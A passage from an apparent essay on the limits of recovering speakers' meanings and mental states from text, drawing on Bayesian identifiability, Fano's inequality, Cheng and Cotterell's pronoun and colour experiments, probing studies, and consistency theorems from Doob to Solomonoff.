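Given φ, the posterior for ψ is the same as the prior. Gustafson (2005) describes this as "no Bayesian learning whatsoever" about ψ. As the data accumulate, the learner becomes certain of φ, and its probabilities for ψ converge to the prior for ψ given the true value of φ.

Now suppose the learner starts with uniform priors, so that every value of *a* and every value of *b* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the two are independent. Imagine that it has read enough to place *ab* between 0.119 and 0.121. If *a* is 0.3, then *b* must be between about 0.397 and 0.403. If *a* is 0.6, *b* must be between about 0.198 and 0.202, a range half as wide. Under a uniform prior, a range half as wide has half the probability. In the limit of unlimited text, the probability density of *a* is therefore proportional to 1/*a* between 0.12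 and 1. For any value x in that range,

P(*a* > x) = ln(1/x) / ln(1/0.12)

The probability that more than half of people have vivid imagery is ln 2 / ln(1/0.12), or 0.33. The central 95 per cent interval for the proportion who have it runs from about 0.13 to 0.95.

This is consistent with the result about odds. The pairs (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2) started out equally likely and remain so. The value 0.3 ends up with twice the density of 0.6 because more of the pairs close to (0.3, 0.4) also fit the text.

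A second learner has the same uniform prior for *a* but expects people with imagery to be more forthcoming. Its prior density for *b* is 2*b*, which has a mean of 2/3 instead of 1/2. After the same unlimited text, its density for *a* is proportional to 1/*a*², and its probability that more than half of people have imagery is 0.14, compared with 0.33 for the first learner. Both learners started with a probability of 0.5 on this question and reasoned correctly from the same evidence, so the difference comes entirely from their assumptions about *b*.

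### Why the probability moved at all

The first learner's probability that most people have imagery fell from 0.5 to 0.33, but the text contains no evidence that vivid imagery is uncommon. The text excludes only values of *a* below 0.12. If the learner had just deleted those values and rescaled the rest of its prior for *a*, the probability would have risen to 0.57.

It fell because the prior linked *a* to the product. If *a* and *b* are independent and uniform, a low product is more likely when *a* is low, so learning that the product is low makes a low *a* more probable. Gustafson calls this *indirect learning*. The data identify φ, and beliefs about ψ change because the prior links ψ to φ. He notes that such links are common even when nobody intends them, because the possible values of ψ often depend on φ. Indirect learning is sound when the learner has good grounds for the link. Someone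 who knew from elsewhere how readily people talk about their imagery could learn a lot about *a* from the same text, though the conclusion would be only as reliable as the assumption about *b*.

Poirier's point that some quantities don't move at all also applies here. Mentions of imagery may be rare because imagery is rare, because people with imagery seldom mention it, or both. One way to measure the part that reticence plays is the ratio

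k = ln *b* / (ln *a* + ln *b*)

If k is 0, everyone with imagery mentions it. If k is 1, everyone has imagery and most never say so. k is 0.43 for the pair (0.3, 0.4) and 0.76 for the pair (0.6, 0.2). Under the first learner's priors, k is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, even after unlimited text. The learner finds out how rare mentions are, but not whether they are rare because few people have imagery or because few of those who have it say so.

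Checking whether a probability has moved is therefore a poor way to tell whether there was direct evidence. The posterior for an identifiable quantity can also stay close to its prior despite direct evidence, simply because the data confirm what the researcher already believed, as *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022) points out.

A better test is to change the prior and see whether the answer changes no matter how much data there is. *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) discusses a case from medical statistics in which it does, the correlation between how patients would do with a treatment and how the same patients would do without it. Nobody observes both outcomes in one patient, so unless the model itself restricts the correlation, its posterior is the same as its prior. The review describes a strategy of separating the identifiable quantities from the unidentifiable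 ones and showing how the conclusions vary with what one assumes about the unidentifiable ones. The comparison between 0.33 and 0.14 does this for imagery.

A Bayesian interval can also leave out values that the data have not ruled out. Moon and Schorfheide, in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that with large samples such an interval can lie entirely inside the identification region. The first learner's interval for *a* stops at 0.95, but a value of 1 fits the text as well as any other, so the text has not made it unlikely that everyone has vivid imagery.

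The probabilities inside the region can still be useful if the prior is sound. Gustafson tested this in 2011 on two medical examples, drawing the true values from the prior the analyst used. The Bayesian posterior typically gave the true value a density 10 to 15 per cent higher than cruder ways of spreading probability over the region did. Most of this gain came from combining the region with the prior, and anything else in the data added only 2.4 per cent in one example and 0.3 per cent in the other. In the first example, the Bayesian method kept its advantage over a flat distribution even when the true values came from a considerably different prior than the analyst's.

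### Small samples, vague words and noise

The imagery problem would remain even if the learner had more text, clearer words and perfect records. A sample of 100 writers would give the product *ab* to within about six percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 to within about 0.6 of a point. With 10,000 writers, the range for *a* is already almost as narrow as it can get. Enough data can distinguish even very similar hypotheses if they are not exactly equivalent. If the true share of writers who mention imagery is 12.0 per cent, it takes about a million writers to reach odds of 100 to 1 against a rival hypothesis that puts it at 12.1 per cent. But no number of writers would shift the odds between (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2), because both predict a share of exactly 12 per cent.

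Both kinds of failure appear in Gustafson's simulations of the two medical tests. In one set, 15 per cent of people had been exposed, and he gave the unidentifiable model a rough prior that the tests were good but not perfect. Its 80 per cent intervals for the share exposed, each computed from 2,000 people, contained the true share in only 4 per cent of 200 runs. With the same prior and different true values, they contained it every time. An identifiable model, which compared two groups with slightly different rates of exposure and had flat priors, also did badly in the first set, where its intervals contained the true share in 23 per cent of runs. That model had too little data, and a large enough sample would have corrected it, whereas a larger sample would only have reduced the unidentifiable model's uncertainty about φ.

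In *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* (Worrall, 2009), John Worrall calls two scientific theories "data equivalent" if both fit the data so far, and "empirically equivalent" if they share all their observational consequences. One can always construct a data-equivalent rival to a theory, but Worrall sees no reason to think that the evidence supports both equally well. The pairs of values for *a* and *b* are empirically equivalent, but the assumptions of the two listeners who gave the blue square a probability of 0.71 are not, since a longer record would distinguish between them.

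Vagueness is a separate problem. People may disagree about how clear an image has to be before it counts as vivid. A precise definition would settle that, but it would not show whether 30 or 60 per cent of people have images that meet it.

A learner can correct for noise if it knows how much there is. If a scanner misses one mention of imagery in ten, the observed share is 0.108, and dividing by 0.9 restores the original 0.12. If the learner doesn't know how often the scanner fails, the failure rate becomes a third unknown in the product, which creates another identification problem.

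### Can the equivalence end?

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), an article about science in general, that scientists should not treat the equivalence of two theories as permanent. Theories are usually defined as empirically equivalent if they have the same observational consequences, as Singh (2022) explains in slides on the article. Laudan and Leplin argue that what counts as observable changes as people invent new instruments. Scientists also need further assumptions, known as *auxiliary hypotheses*, to derive predictions from a theory, and these change too. Two theories that are now equivalent may therefore come to make different predictions.

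The host, for example, puts the chance of refusing a second bowl at 0.3 for pleased guests and 0.6 for polite ones. On the original soup model, half of the guests who call the soup fine will refuse more, while on the swapped model only 40 per cent will. The host can therefore find out which model is right by counting how many of them refuse.

Laudan and Leplin are right that hypotheses are equivalent only relative to a body of evidence. A new instrument, or seeing someone refuse a bowl of soup, might distinguish hypotheses that predict exactly the same text. But the claim here is that an ideal learner could recover internal states from text, and a learner that receives only text has no access to this other evidence.

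Even if someone writes down every remark and every refusal, the learner still has to know how refusals relate to pleasure. If it has only the records, it must also consider a model in which pleased guests say "fine" with probability 0.8 and refuse more with probability 0.6, while polite guests do so with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. This model swaps the original model's probabilities between the two groups and predicts exactly the same records. The host could decide between the first two models only by already knowing how refusals relate to pleasure, and to learn that, somebody must have been able to tell which guests were pleased.

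Participants in the wider debate disagree about whether auxiliary hypotheses can get support of their own. A 1997 book by Leplin relies on the claim that they can. Husain Sarkar, in *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination* (2000), objects that Leplin inconsistently admits only auxiliary hypotheses that fit well with already confirmed theories.

A defender of recovery could answer that text itself contains a great deal of auxiliary knowledge, including reports of psychology experiments. This is a good reason to be slow to call two hypotheses equivalent. The imagery example, for instance, assumes that nothing else people write depends on whether they have imagery, which is probably false. But the definition of equivalence covers every possible text, including every report of an experiment, so two hypotheses are not equivalent if any text would favour one of them. Deciding between hypotheses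 that are equivalent requires knowledge from a source other than text.

Laudan and Leplin's second argument is that evidence can support a theory without being one of its consequences. Suppose a general theory of the brain implies that 60 per cent of people have vivid imagery, and also implies something unrelated that turns out to be true. This finding supports the general theory and, through it, the figure of 60 per cent, even though the rival figure of 30 per cent has the same consequences for what people write about imagery. In Bayesian terms, the finding is more probable if the figure is 60 per cent than if it is 30. Two hypotheses can therefore have the same logical consequences and still give some evidence different probabilities. A learner that has only text can gain from the finding only if reports of it are also more probable under one hypothesis, in which case the hypotheses are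 not observationally equivalent with respect to text.

One could also argue that equivalent hypotheses are two ways of stating the same theory, and so are not rivals. Magnus (2010) discusses this as the "identical rivals" response, and describes one argument that it is presumptively always appropriate and another, taken from Laudan and Leplin, that it never is. The response may suit some theories in physics, but not the imagery example. If *a* is 0.12 and *b* is 1, everyone who has vivid imagery mentions it in writing. A single person who has it and never writes about it would make that hypothesis false, though the text would not show it.

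## How much a single utterance can reveal

Even with the correct speaker model, a host can put the chance that Ann likes the soup she calls "fine" at only one in three. The host lacks information about Ann tonight, and her remark contains only a little of it. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a way to measure how much.

### Measuring information in bits

The *entropy* of an unknown quantity is the average uncertainty about it, in bits. For a speaker's meaning M, it is

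H(M) = −Σ P(m) × log₂ P(m)

where the sum covers every meaning m that the speaker might have. When all the meanings are equally likely, the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so two possibilities make 1 bit and ten make 3.32 bits.

The same measure works for any internal state. The host starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether Ann is pleased or polite. If she says the soup is fine, the odds become 2 to 1 that she is polite, which leaves 0.92 bits. If she says anything else, as pleased guests do 60 per cent of the time and polite ones 20 per cent, the odds become 3 to 1 that she is pleased, which leaves 0.81 bits. The host hears "fine" 60 per cent of the time, so the average uncertainty after Ann's remark is 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.88 bits. This is the *conditional entropy* H(M | U), where U is the utterance. The difference between the two averages is the *mutual information*:

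I(M; U) = H(M) − H(M | U) = 0.12 bits

A particular remark can still leave a listener less certain. A host who was 90 per cent sure that Ann liked the soup would be only 82 per cent sure after hearing her say it was fine. Mutual information is never negative because it averages over everything she might have said.

Processing the remark cannot add information about Ann, whether the host translates it into French or feeds it to a language model and studies the internal activations. The result depends on her state only through the words she used. By the *data-processing inequality*, nothing computed from an utterance has more mutual information with the meaning than the utterance itself.

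### From bits to mistakes

*Fano's inequality* turns leftover uncertainty into a minimum rate of error. If a listener chooses among n possible meanings and is wrong with probability e, then

H(M | U) ≤ H₂(e) + e × log₂(n − 1)

Here H₂(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability e. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the two terms by imagining that someone checks the listener's guess. Learning whether the guess is right provides at most H₂(e) bits. If it is wrong, which happens with probability e, the intended meaning is one of the other n − 1, and identifying it takes at most log₂(n − 1) more bits.

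With two possibilities, the last term in Fano's inequality is zero, so a host with 0.88 bits of uncertainty left can be right at most 70.5 per cent of the time. The host's best strategy is to guess "polite" after "fine" and "pleased" after anything else, which is right 70 per cent of the time. The limit is not always this close to the best achievable accuracy.

For longer lists, Scarlett and Cevher show that reliably picking out one of n possibilities takes roughly log₂ n yes-or-no observations, or about twenty for a million. Ordinary sentences can carry this much information. Shannon had a person guess each character of printed English from those before it, and estimated that the text has about 1 bit of entropy per character. *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024) used language models to make similar estimates for whole clauses in a set of narratives, and attributed about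 half of a clause's information to its meaning and half to its wording. Very roughly, then, a 40-character clause carries 20 bits of meaning, which is enough to single out one of a million equally likely messages but far too little to convey everything the speaker believed, wanted, perceived and felt at the time.

Speakers also avoid using these bits to convey what their listeners already know. *Designing Statistical Language Learners* explains that if listeners have strong expectations about what someone will mean, the entropy is low before anyone speaks, so a short utterance is enough. *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023) describes an argument by Piantadosi and colleagues that this is why languages are ambiguous. When a listener can infer some of the meaning from context, putting all of it into words would be inefficient. If that is right, a transcript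 without its context is missing information that the speaker had good reason to leave out.

### Meaning, context and utterance

Cheng and Cotterell turn this into a limit on what text can reveal about intended meaning. In their model, a context C influences the meaning M that a speaker intends, and the speaker chooses the utterance U in the light of both. The listener, who shares the context, uses U and C to infer the meaning. Someone who has only the utterance is left with an uncertainty of H(M | U), which splits into two parts:

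H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows the context. The second is the information the context adds once the listener has heard the utterance.

Their first theorem applies Fano's inequality to this quantity. If there are n possible meanings, the probability p that a decoder (any procedure for guessing the meaning) is right satisfies

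p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(n − 1)

Since p is on both sides of the inequality, Cheng and Cotterell solve numerically for the largest value that satisfies it. The theorem also covers meanings with no upper limit, such as numbers. People mention very large numbers so rarely that a finite list covers almost all the numbers they mention, and the bound for that list needs only a small correction.

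By the data-processing inequality, the limit applies to every possible representation of the utterance, including the internal activity of any language model. Training on more text can improve the representation but cannot put into it what the utterance lacks. The proof does assume that the decoder has no other source of information about the occasion. A learner that had read the speaker's diary for that evening would know something about M that did not come through U, so the limit would not apply to it. (Cheng and Cotterell note that William Merrill and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by asking what a program can compute from text.)

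To test the theorem, Cheng and Cotterell invented languages with 10 equally likely meanings, 10 contexts and 15 utterances. Ten of the utterances are informative, and each has one fixed meaning. The meaning of the other five depends on the context. Utterance 11, for example, means 3 in context 2 and 4 in context 3. A listener who knows the context can always work out the meaning, but one who hears only utterance 11 learns nothing about it, because all ten meanings are still equally likely. Knowing only the context doesn't narrow down the meaning either, so all the information comes from combining the two.

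The languages differ in how often speakers use the informative utterances. If speakers use them half the time, the utterance leaves an average of 1.66 bits of uncertainty, all of which the context would remove. The best decoder is right every time it receives an informative utterance and one time in ten otherwise, which makes it right 55 per cent of the time overall. The theorem allows up to 74 per cent accuracy. The table shows this calculation and the same one for the six languages that Cheng and Cotterell tested.

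| Share of informative utterances | Uncertainty left, in bits | Best possible accuracy | Theorem's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.32 | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 2.66 | 28% | 48% |
| 40% | 1.99 | 46% | 66% |
| 50% | 1.66 | 55% | 74% |
| 60% | 1.33 | 64% | 81% |
| 80% | 0.66 | 82% | 92% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The ceiling is exact at the two ends but much too high in between, because an average of 1.66 bits of uncertainty can arise in different ways. In another language, every utterance might give one meaning a probability of 74 per cent and make the other nine equally likely. That would also leave 1.66 bits, and a decoder could reach the ceiling. In Cheng and Cotterell's language, half of the utterances identify the meaning and the other half reveal nothing about it, so even the best decoder would guess correctly less often. The small neural networks they trained on their languages always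 stayed below the ceiling, as the theorem requires, but a decoder's distance from the ceiling does not measure how much better it could have done.

### Meanings that vary continuously

A colour or a length can take any value in a range, so no listener could recover it exactly. Cheng and Cotterell therefore ask how often a decoder can come within some tolerance ε of the intended meaning. They choose as many reference points as they can while keeping every pair at least 2ε apart (a *packing*), and assign every meaning to its nearest reference point. They argue that a decoder whose guess is within ε of the meaning must also have found the right reference point. If so, the first theorem's limit on finding the reference point also applies to coming within ε of the meaning.

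This step holds for meanings that are themselves reference points, but it can fail for those in between. Suppose a friend is equally likely to arrive at any time between noon and two, and tells you only "before one" or "after one". Your tolerance is half an hour, so the reference points are noon, one o'clock and two o'clock. If you guess 12:30 for "before one" and 1:30 for "after one", you are always within half an hour. But you have only an even chance of naming the nearest reference point, since it is noon if your friend arrives at 12:20 and one o'clock if your friend arrives at 12:40. Cheng and Cotterell's method gives a ceiling of 77 per cent on your success at this task, although you always succeed. The second theorem is therefore wrong as they state it.

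A weaker limit does hold. Duchi and Wainwright (2013), in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation*, prove one that does not use reference points. For meanings that are equally likely over a whole region, the probability of missing by t or more is at least

1 − [I(M; U) + 1] / log₂(V / v)

where V is the volume of the region and v is the largest volume that lies within t of any one guess. With a tolerance of half an hour, this correctly puts no limit on guesses about your friend's arrival. With a tolerance of one minute, it says that you will miss at least 66 per cent of the time. You would in fact miss 97 per cent of the time, so this limit is loose as well. But it confirms the general point that an utterance with little information cannot give a precise value.

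Cheng and Cotterell's test was unlikely to expose the problem. They describe the meanings in their continuous languages as evenly distributed over a square, but according to their appendix, they drew every meaning from within 0.1 of a reference point, where the faulty step has the least effect.

### Missing pronouns and colour names

For natural language, Cheng and Cotterell needed utterances whose intended meanings were known. Their first set comes from Mandarin, where speakers often leave out pronouns that are obvious from context. A speaker can ask a dinner companion the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" to mean "Do you have chewing gum?" The task is to work out which pronoun the speaker meant.

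The sentences are Chinese and English television subtitles that Wang, Tu and colleagues (2018) collected for *Translating Pro-Drop Languages with Reconstruction Models*. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 904,996 with exactly one pronoun, spoken or missing. It was missing in 20.3 per cent of them. There were 12 possible pronouns, and a simple baseline that returns the spoken pronoun, or "I" if it is missing, was right 85 per cent of the time. Cheng and Cotterell give the ceiling from the first theorem as 93 per cent in one passage and 94 per cent in another.

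Cheng and Cotterell then took six models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), three trained on text and three on text and images. They trained a small network to predict the pronoun from each model's internal activity, and reported the best result across all layers and settings. All six models scored below the ceiling, and none did much better than the baseline. They conclude that the sentences contain little information about the missing pronouns.

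The overall scores make the task look easier than it is. Sentences with a spoken pronoun contribute 80 of the baseline's 85 points, so the baseline gets only about a quarter of the missing pronouns right. The ceiling for missing pronouns is about two thirds.

The true limit for a reader of whole sentences may also be higher than 93 or 94 per cent. Cheng and Cotterell count only 13 possible utterances, the 12 pronouns and the absence of one, and they appear to have calculated the limit from these. But the models read whole sentences, and the rest of a sentence can help to identify a missing pronoun; for example, a question about chewing gum suggests "you". Wang and colleagues trained a program to restore missing pronouns from the Chinese alone, and it scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong pronouns. That score is not directly comparable with the baseline's one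 in four, but it suggests that Chinese text contains more information than Cheng and Cotterell's networks extracted.

The "true" pronouns are also an imperfect record of what speakers meant, because a program inferred them by matching each Chinese line with its English counterpart. The program scored 93 on the same measure.

The second set comes from a game in which two people see the same three colour chips. One describes a target chip, for instance as "Darkish red", and the other clicks on the chip they think it is. Cheng and Cotterell used 38,975 rounds in which the listener clicked on the target. They placed the colours in a space where distance roughly matches how different two colours look, and rescaled each of its three dimensions from 0 to 1. They calculated a ceiling of 70 per cent at a tolerance of 0.2, and all six models stayed below it.

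This ceiling depends on the second theorem, so it is not a proven limit. It also depends on an estimate of how much information the descriptions carry about the colours, which Cheng and Cotterell obtained by training a classifier on the models' own features. A classifier that uses the words poorly can underestimate this information, which makes the ceiling too low.

The game shows how context reduces the information a description needs to convey. The listener only has to choose one of three chips, which takes at most 1.58 bits, so "darkish red" is enough if the other two are green and blue. The decoder has to find the same colour among all possible colours, and a description that is enough for the listener can still leave most of that colour unspecified.

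### When the text supplies its own context

The decoder in these experiments receives one utterance at a time. The claim about ideal learners, however, concerns people's text as a whole, in which much of a sentence's context comes from the sentences around it. Cheng and Cotterell include earlier conversation in their definition of context, and *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context* (2020) defines a word's context as the text before and after it.

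To allow for this, we can divide the context into the surrounding text T and everything else, R. Someone who reads the whole text is left with an uncertainty of

H(M | U, T) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; R | U, T)

The last term is what the unwritten part of the situation would add for someone who had already read everything. The first theorem still applies, with this quantity in place of H(M | U), but Cheng and Cotterell did not measure it. They suggest extending their work by adding context.

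How much a single utterance reveals probably varies a great deal between kinds of text. Wang and colleagues found that Chinese television dialogue leaves out about 27 per cent of pronouns, compared with only 7 per cent in news reports. Journalists write for strangers who cannot see what they see, so they have to put more of the context into words. Researchers who generalize from single lines of dialogue may therefore greatly overestimate how much is missing from a newspaper or a novel.

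More text also helps with states that last. If Ann either likes the host's soup in general or does not, and each of her remarks depends only on that, the information in them can add up. Scarlett and Cevher show that the total is at most the sum of the information in each remark. At 0.12 bits each, the host would need at least eight remarks to be right 99 per cent of the time, and in practice needs about thirty even with the best use of the evidence. But if her opinion changes from one evening to the next, her other remarks provide little information about tonight. Text can reveal a stable trait much better than a passing thought, provided that the rival hypotheses about the trait make different predictions about the text.

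The context may also reveal less about meaning than Cheng and Cotterell assume. They treat H(M | U, C) as small in natural conversation and as zero in their experiments, where zero means that a listener who knows the context always understands. In real conversations, people misunderstand each other and have to ask what the other person meant. Keeping only the successful rounds of the colour game does not solve this, because a listener who guesses at random still picks the right chip one time in three. The limit on text alone does not depend on the assumption, since it uses only the total H(M | U), but the conclusion that the missing information is in the context does. Some of that information may be available only to the speaker, as when Sita means an animal and everyone around her sees a cricket bat.

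### Inferring intent from a message

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), by independent researcher Alex Kwon, describes an experiment that shows what can be inferred when the relevant context is in the text. In each message, someone shares something they made and wants either recognition or criticism. The two messages in each pair end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," and differ only in what comes before. In the first version, the sender says more or less openly which response they want. In a harder version, they only mention a circumstance, such as "it's a birthday present for my mom" or "it's going in my portfolio".

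Kwon fitted a *linear probe*, a readout of a language model's internal activity like the one Andreas used, to tell the two intentions apart just before the model replied. In the harder version, the probes were right 87 to 95 per cent of the time across six language models. A classifier based only on which words a message contained was right 65 per cent of the time. When the two intentions are equally common, Fano's inequality also gives the minimum information a message must carry for a given success rate. A rate of 87 per cent requires at least 0.44 of the 1 bit needed to settle the question, and 95 per cent requires at least 0.71 bits.

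This does not conflict with the first theorem. Cheng and Cotterell would treat the birthday as part of the context that a decoder never sees, whereas Kwon includes it in the message. The final words are identical, so the probes could recover nothing from them alone.

A birthday present is a warmer subject than a portfolio, so a probe might detect warmth instead of intent. To check, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each intention, trained the probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. It was right 83 per cent of the time on one model and 63 per cent on another, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Warmth, or something related to it, may therefore explain part of the original result. On a second contrast, between senders who want support and senders who want help, the probe was right 71 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the words alone.

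The models' responses did not always reflect what the probes could detect. When the sender clearly wanted only recognition, one model still offered feedback about a third of the time, and two others did so slightly more often. A listener's response is therefore an unreliable measure of how much the message revealed.

The labels are the more serious limitation. The probe only has to choose between two intentions, which it learns from examples that Kwon had already sorted. Kwon also wrote the messages, so there was no real sender whose intention could confirm a label. The labels record what a reader would expect the sender of such a message to want, and that expectation could be wrong. For example, someone giving their mother a birdhouse might want to hear about a loose nail before she does.

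## What unlimited text guarantees, and what depends on the prior

A single remark may carry too little information to settle what a speaker meant, but the argument for recovery assumes that the learner has unlimited text. Its third premise is that an ideal Bayesian learner with enough text reaches the best possible prediction. Mathematicians have proved several versions of this premise, all with conditions on the prior. The versions differ in whether the learner identifies the source of its evidence or only learns to predict what that source will produce next.

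### Learning the true hypothesis

Suppose a learner is estimating a quantity θ, such as the share of writers who mention mental imagery. It starts with a prior over the possible values of θ and sees an endless series of independent observations whose probabilities depend on θ. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if θ is identifiable, the learner's posterior will concentrate ever more closely around the true value, except possibly when that value lies in a set to which the prior gives probability zero.

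*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. In outline, the share of each kind of observation in an endless series settles at its true probability, so the data determine the whole distribution. If θ is identifiable, only one value of θ fits that distribution.

In the imagery example, Doob's theorem therefore guarantees that the learner will find the product *ab*, but it guarantees nothing about *a*, the share of people who have vivid imagery.

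The exceptions can matter too. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a learner who starts out certain that θ is 0. This learner will never discover any other value, yet the theorem still holds because the prior gave every other value zero probability. Miller replies that the problem is a badly chosen prior. If θ is a finite list of numbers and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume. But he concedes that the theorem doesn't show whether a particular value is an exception. When θ has infinitely many components, the exceptions can be very numerous even if the prior looks sensible.

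### Growing more certain of the wrong answer

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain when such failures occur. If each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, like the roll of a die, the learner finds the truth as long as the prior does not exclude it. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, that condition is not enough. Text falls in the second case because sentences have no maximum length.

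David Freedman constructed an example in 1963. The observations are positive whole numbers, such as sentence lengths, and they follow a geometric distribution (each number's probability is a fixed fraction of the previous number's) with parameter 1/4. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, however small. Yet the learner becomes more and more certain of a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, whose average differs from the true one by a factor of three.

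This can happen because a hypothesis may be almost right about sentences of common lengths but give far too little probability to rare, long ones. Each long sentence then counts heavily against it. If the prior puts weight near the truth only on hypotheses like this, a hypothesis that is moderately wrong about everything can end up with a higher posterior probability.

Diaconis and Freedman report that the usual Bayesian reaction was "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." They therefore looked at priors that practising Bayesians had recommended. One case involves estimating a quantity from measurements whose errors are symmetric but of unknown shape. For some shapes, the Bayesian estimate settles near one of two wrong values, equally far from the truth on either side, each about half the time. The simple average of the measurements would have given the right answer.

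A learner can avoid Doob's exceptions by giving the true hypothesis a positive probability, because the exceptions have a total probability of zero. Freedman's prior gave weight to every neighbourhood of the truth but none to the truth itself. Positive probability protects only the hypotheses that receive it. In *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, Freedman and Diaconis (1983) took priors that always lead to the truth and mixed them with extra weight on a single hypothesis. The resulting priors can fail when some other hypothesis is true.

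### Agreeing about the future

Doob's theorem in this form assumes independent observations, but the sentences of a text depend on each other. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that does not require independence. It compares two learners who see the same evidence and measures their disagreement by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event. If the first learner gives a positive probability to everything that the second considers possible, the second is certain in advance that their disagreement will shrink to zero.

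We can apply the theorem to a single learner by replacing the second learner with the true source. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does this for a learner that averages over many hypotheses. If the learner gives the true source a positive weight, its predictions come to match the best possible ones. This result is the strongest support for premise 3.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* illustrates the theorem with a coin. A sceptic initially gives heads a probability of 0.11, and an optimist gives it 0.89. After 600 simulated tosses of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. Their largest disagreement about any future event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. This gap closes more slowly because it covers events such as the share of heads in the very long run, which depends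 on the coin's exact bias.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition on the priors is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. For example, if one person is certain that the coin's bias is 0.6 and another is certain that it is 0.7, no number of tosses will make them agree.

The two learners in the imagery example meet the condition. Given unlimited text, they will agree about the probability of every future remark but still disagree about how many people have vivid imagery.

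### Solomonoff induction

Nobody knows the true source of human text, so it is hard to be sure that a prior includes it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a prior that covers every source a computer program could describe. It starts from a universal programming language, one that can express any computation. Each program p describes a possible source and gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a text x is the weighted sum of the probabilities that all these sources give it:

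M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p)) × P(x | p)

Suppose the true source is μ, and the shortest program for it is K bits long. That program alone contributes 2^(−K) × μ(x) to the sum, so M(x) can never be smaller than this. The logarithm of the ratio μ(x)/M(x) therefore never exceeds K × ln 2, however long the text becomes. Each time the learner predicts a bit, the expected increase in this logarithm is at least twice the square of the error in its prediction. Adding up all the predictions gives the bound:

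Σₜ E[(predicted probability − true probability)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

The sum covers every bit of an endless text. If K is 1,000, the total is at most about 347. Predictions that are wrong by 0.1 or more add at least 0.01 each, so the learner should expect to make at most about 34,700 of them. All its other predictions, without end, will be closer than that. The bound does not say when the bad predictions will come, and the shortest program for the source of human text is surely much longer than 1,000 bits. Still, the result is remarkable, because the learner needs no knowledge of the source except that some program describes it. (As a reader points out in the comments on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), the prior gives zero probability to sequences that no program can generate.)

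The bound applies only to prediction. The source μ is a probability distribution over text, and K is the length of the shortest program for that distribution. Worlds that produce the same text, like those in the imagery example, therefore have the same K and the same bound. Knowing which of them was real would not improve the learner's predictions.

### Producing a language without identifying it

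Research on language learning shows how much prediction and identification can differ. In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could work out a language's grammar from an endless stream of correct sentences. Cheng and Cotterell summarise his classic result as showing that a learner who sees only correct sentences cannot in general be sure of settling on the right grammar.

A toy language whose "sentences" are whole numbers shows the difficulty. The language either allows every whole number, including negatives, or has a floor of −1, −2, or some lower number and allows only numbers from the floor up. A teacher lists numbers from −1 up until the learner guesses that the floor is −1, then says −2 and continues until the learner guesses −2, and so on. If the learner can identify every language with a floor, it will keep changing its guess forever. The teacher's list eventually includes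 every whole number, so the correct answer is that there is no floor, and the learner never settles on it.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when a learner can avoid this trap. Each language must have a finite set of telltale sentences that no smaller candidate language contains in full. The language without a floor has no such set, because any finite collection of numbers is also compatible with some floor. According to Cheng and Cotterell, the grammars linguists propose for natural languages fail Angluin's condition too.

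Gold's teacher can choose sentences to mislead the learner. James Horning showed in 1969 that the problem becomes easier if the sentences are drawn at random from a grammar that gives each one a probability. The learner can then treat the absence of a sentence as evidence. Suppose that without a floor, one number in 32 would be below −5. If the learner sees 200 numbers and none is below −5, the odds in favour of a floor at −5 rise by a factor of about 570. Horning proved that a Bayesian learner can find the right grammar for a broad class of grammars, but it still cannot distinguish between two grammars that give every sentence the same probability.

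In *'Ideal Learning' of Natural Language* (2007), Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi extended the positive results. They used Solomonoff's approach to show that an ideal learner who hears only what people actually say can learn to predict it, and they proved an upper limit on the learner's expected mistakes about which sentences are grammatical. The learner does not need to find the true grammar.

In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan kept Gold's hostile teacher but changed the learner's task to producing new correct sentences. They proved that for any countable list of infinite languages, some method eventually produces only correct sentences that the teacher has not yet used. In the toy language, the learner can do this without ever making a mistake by always naming a number larger than any it has heard, even though it never finds out whether there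 is a floor.

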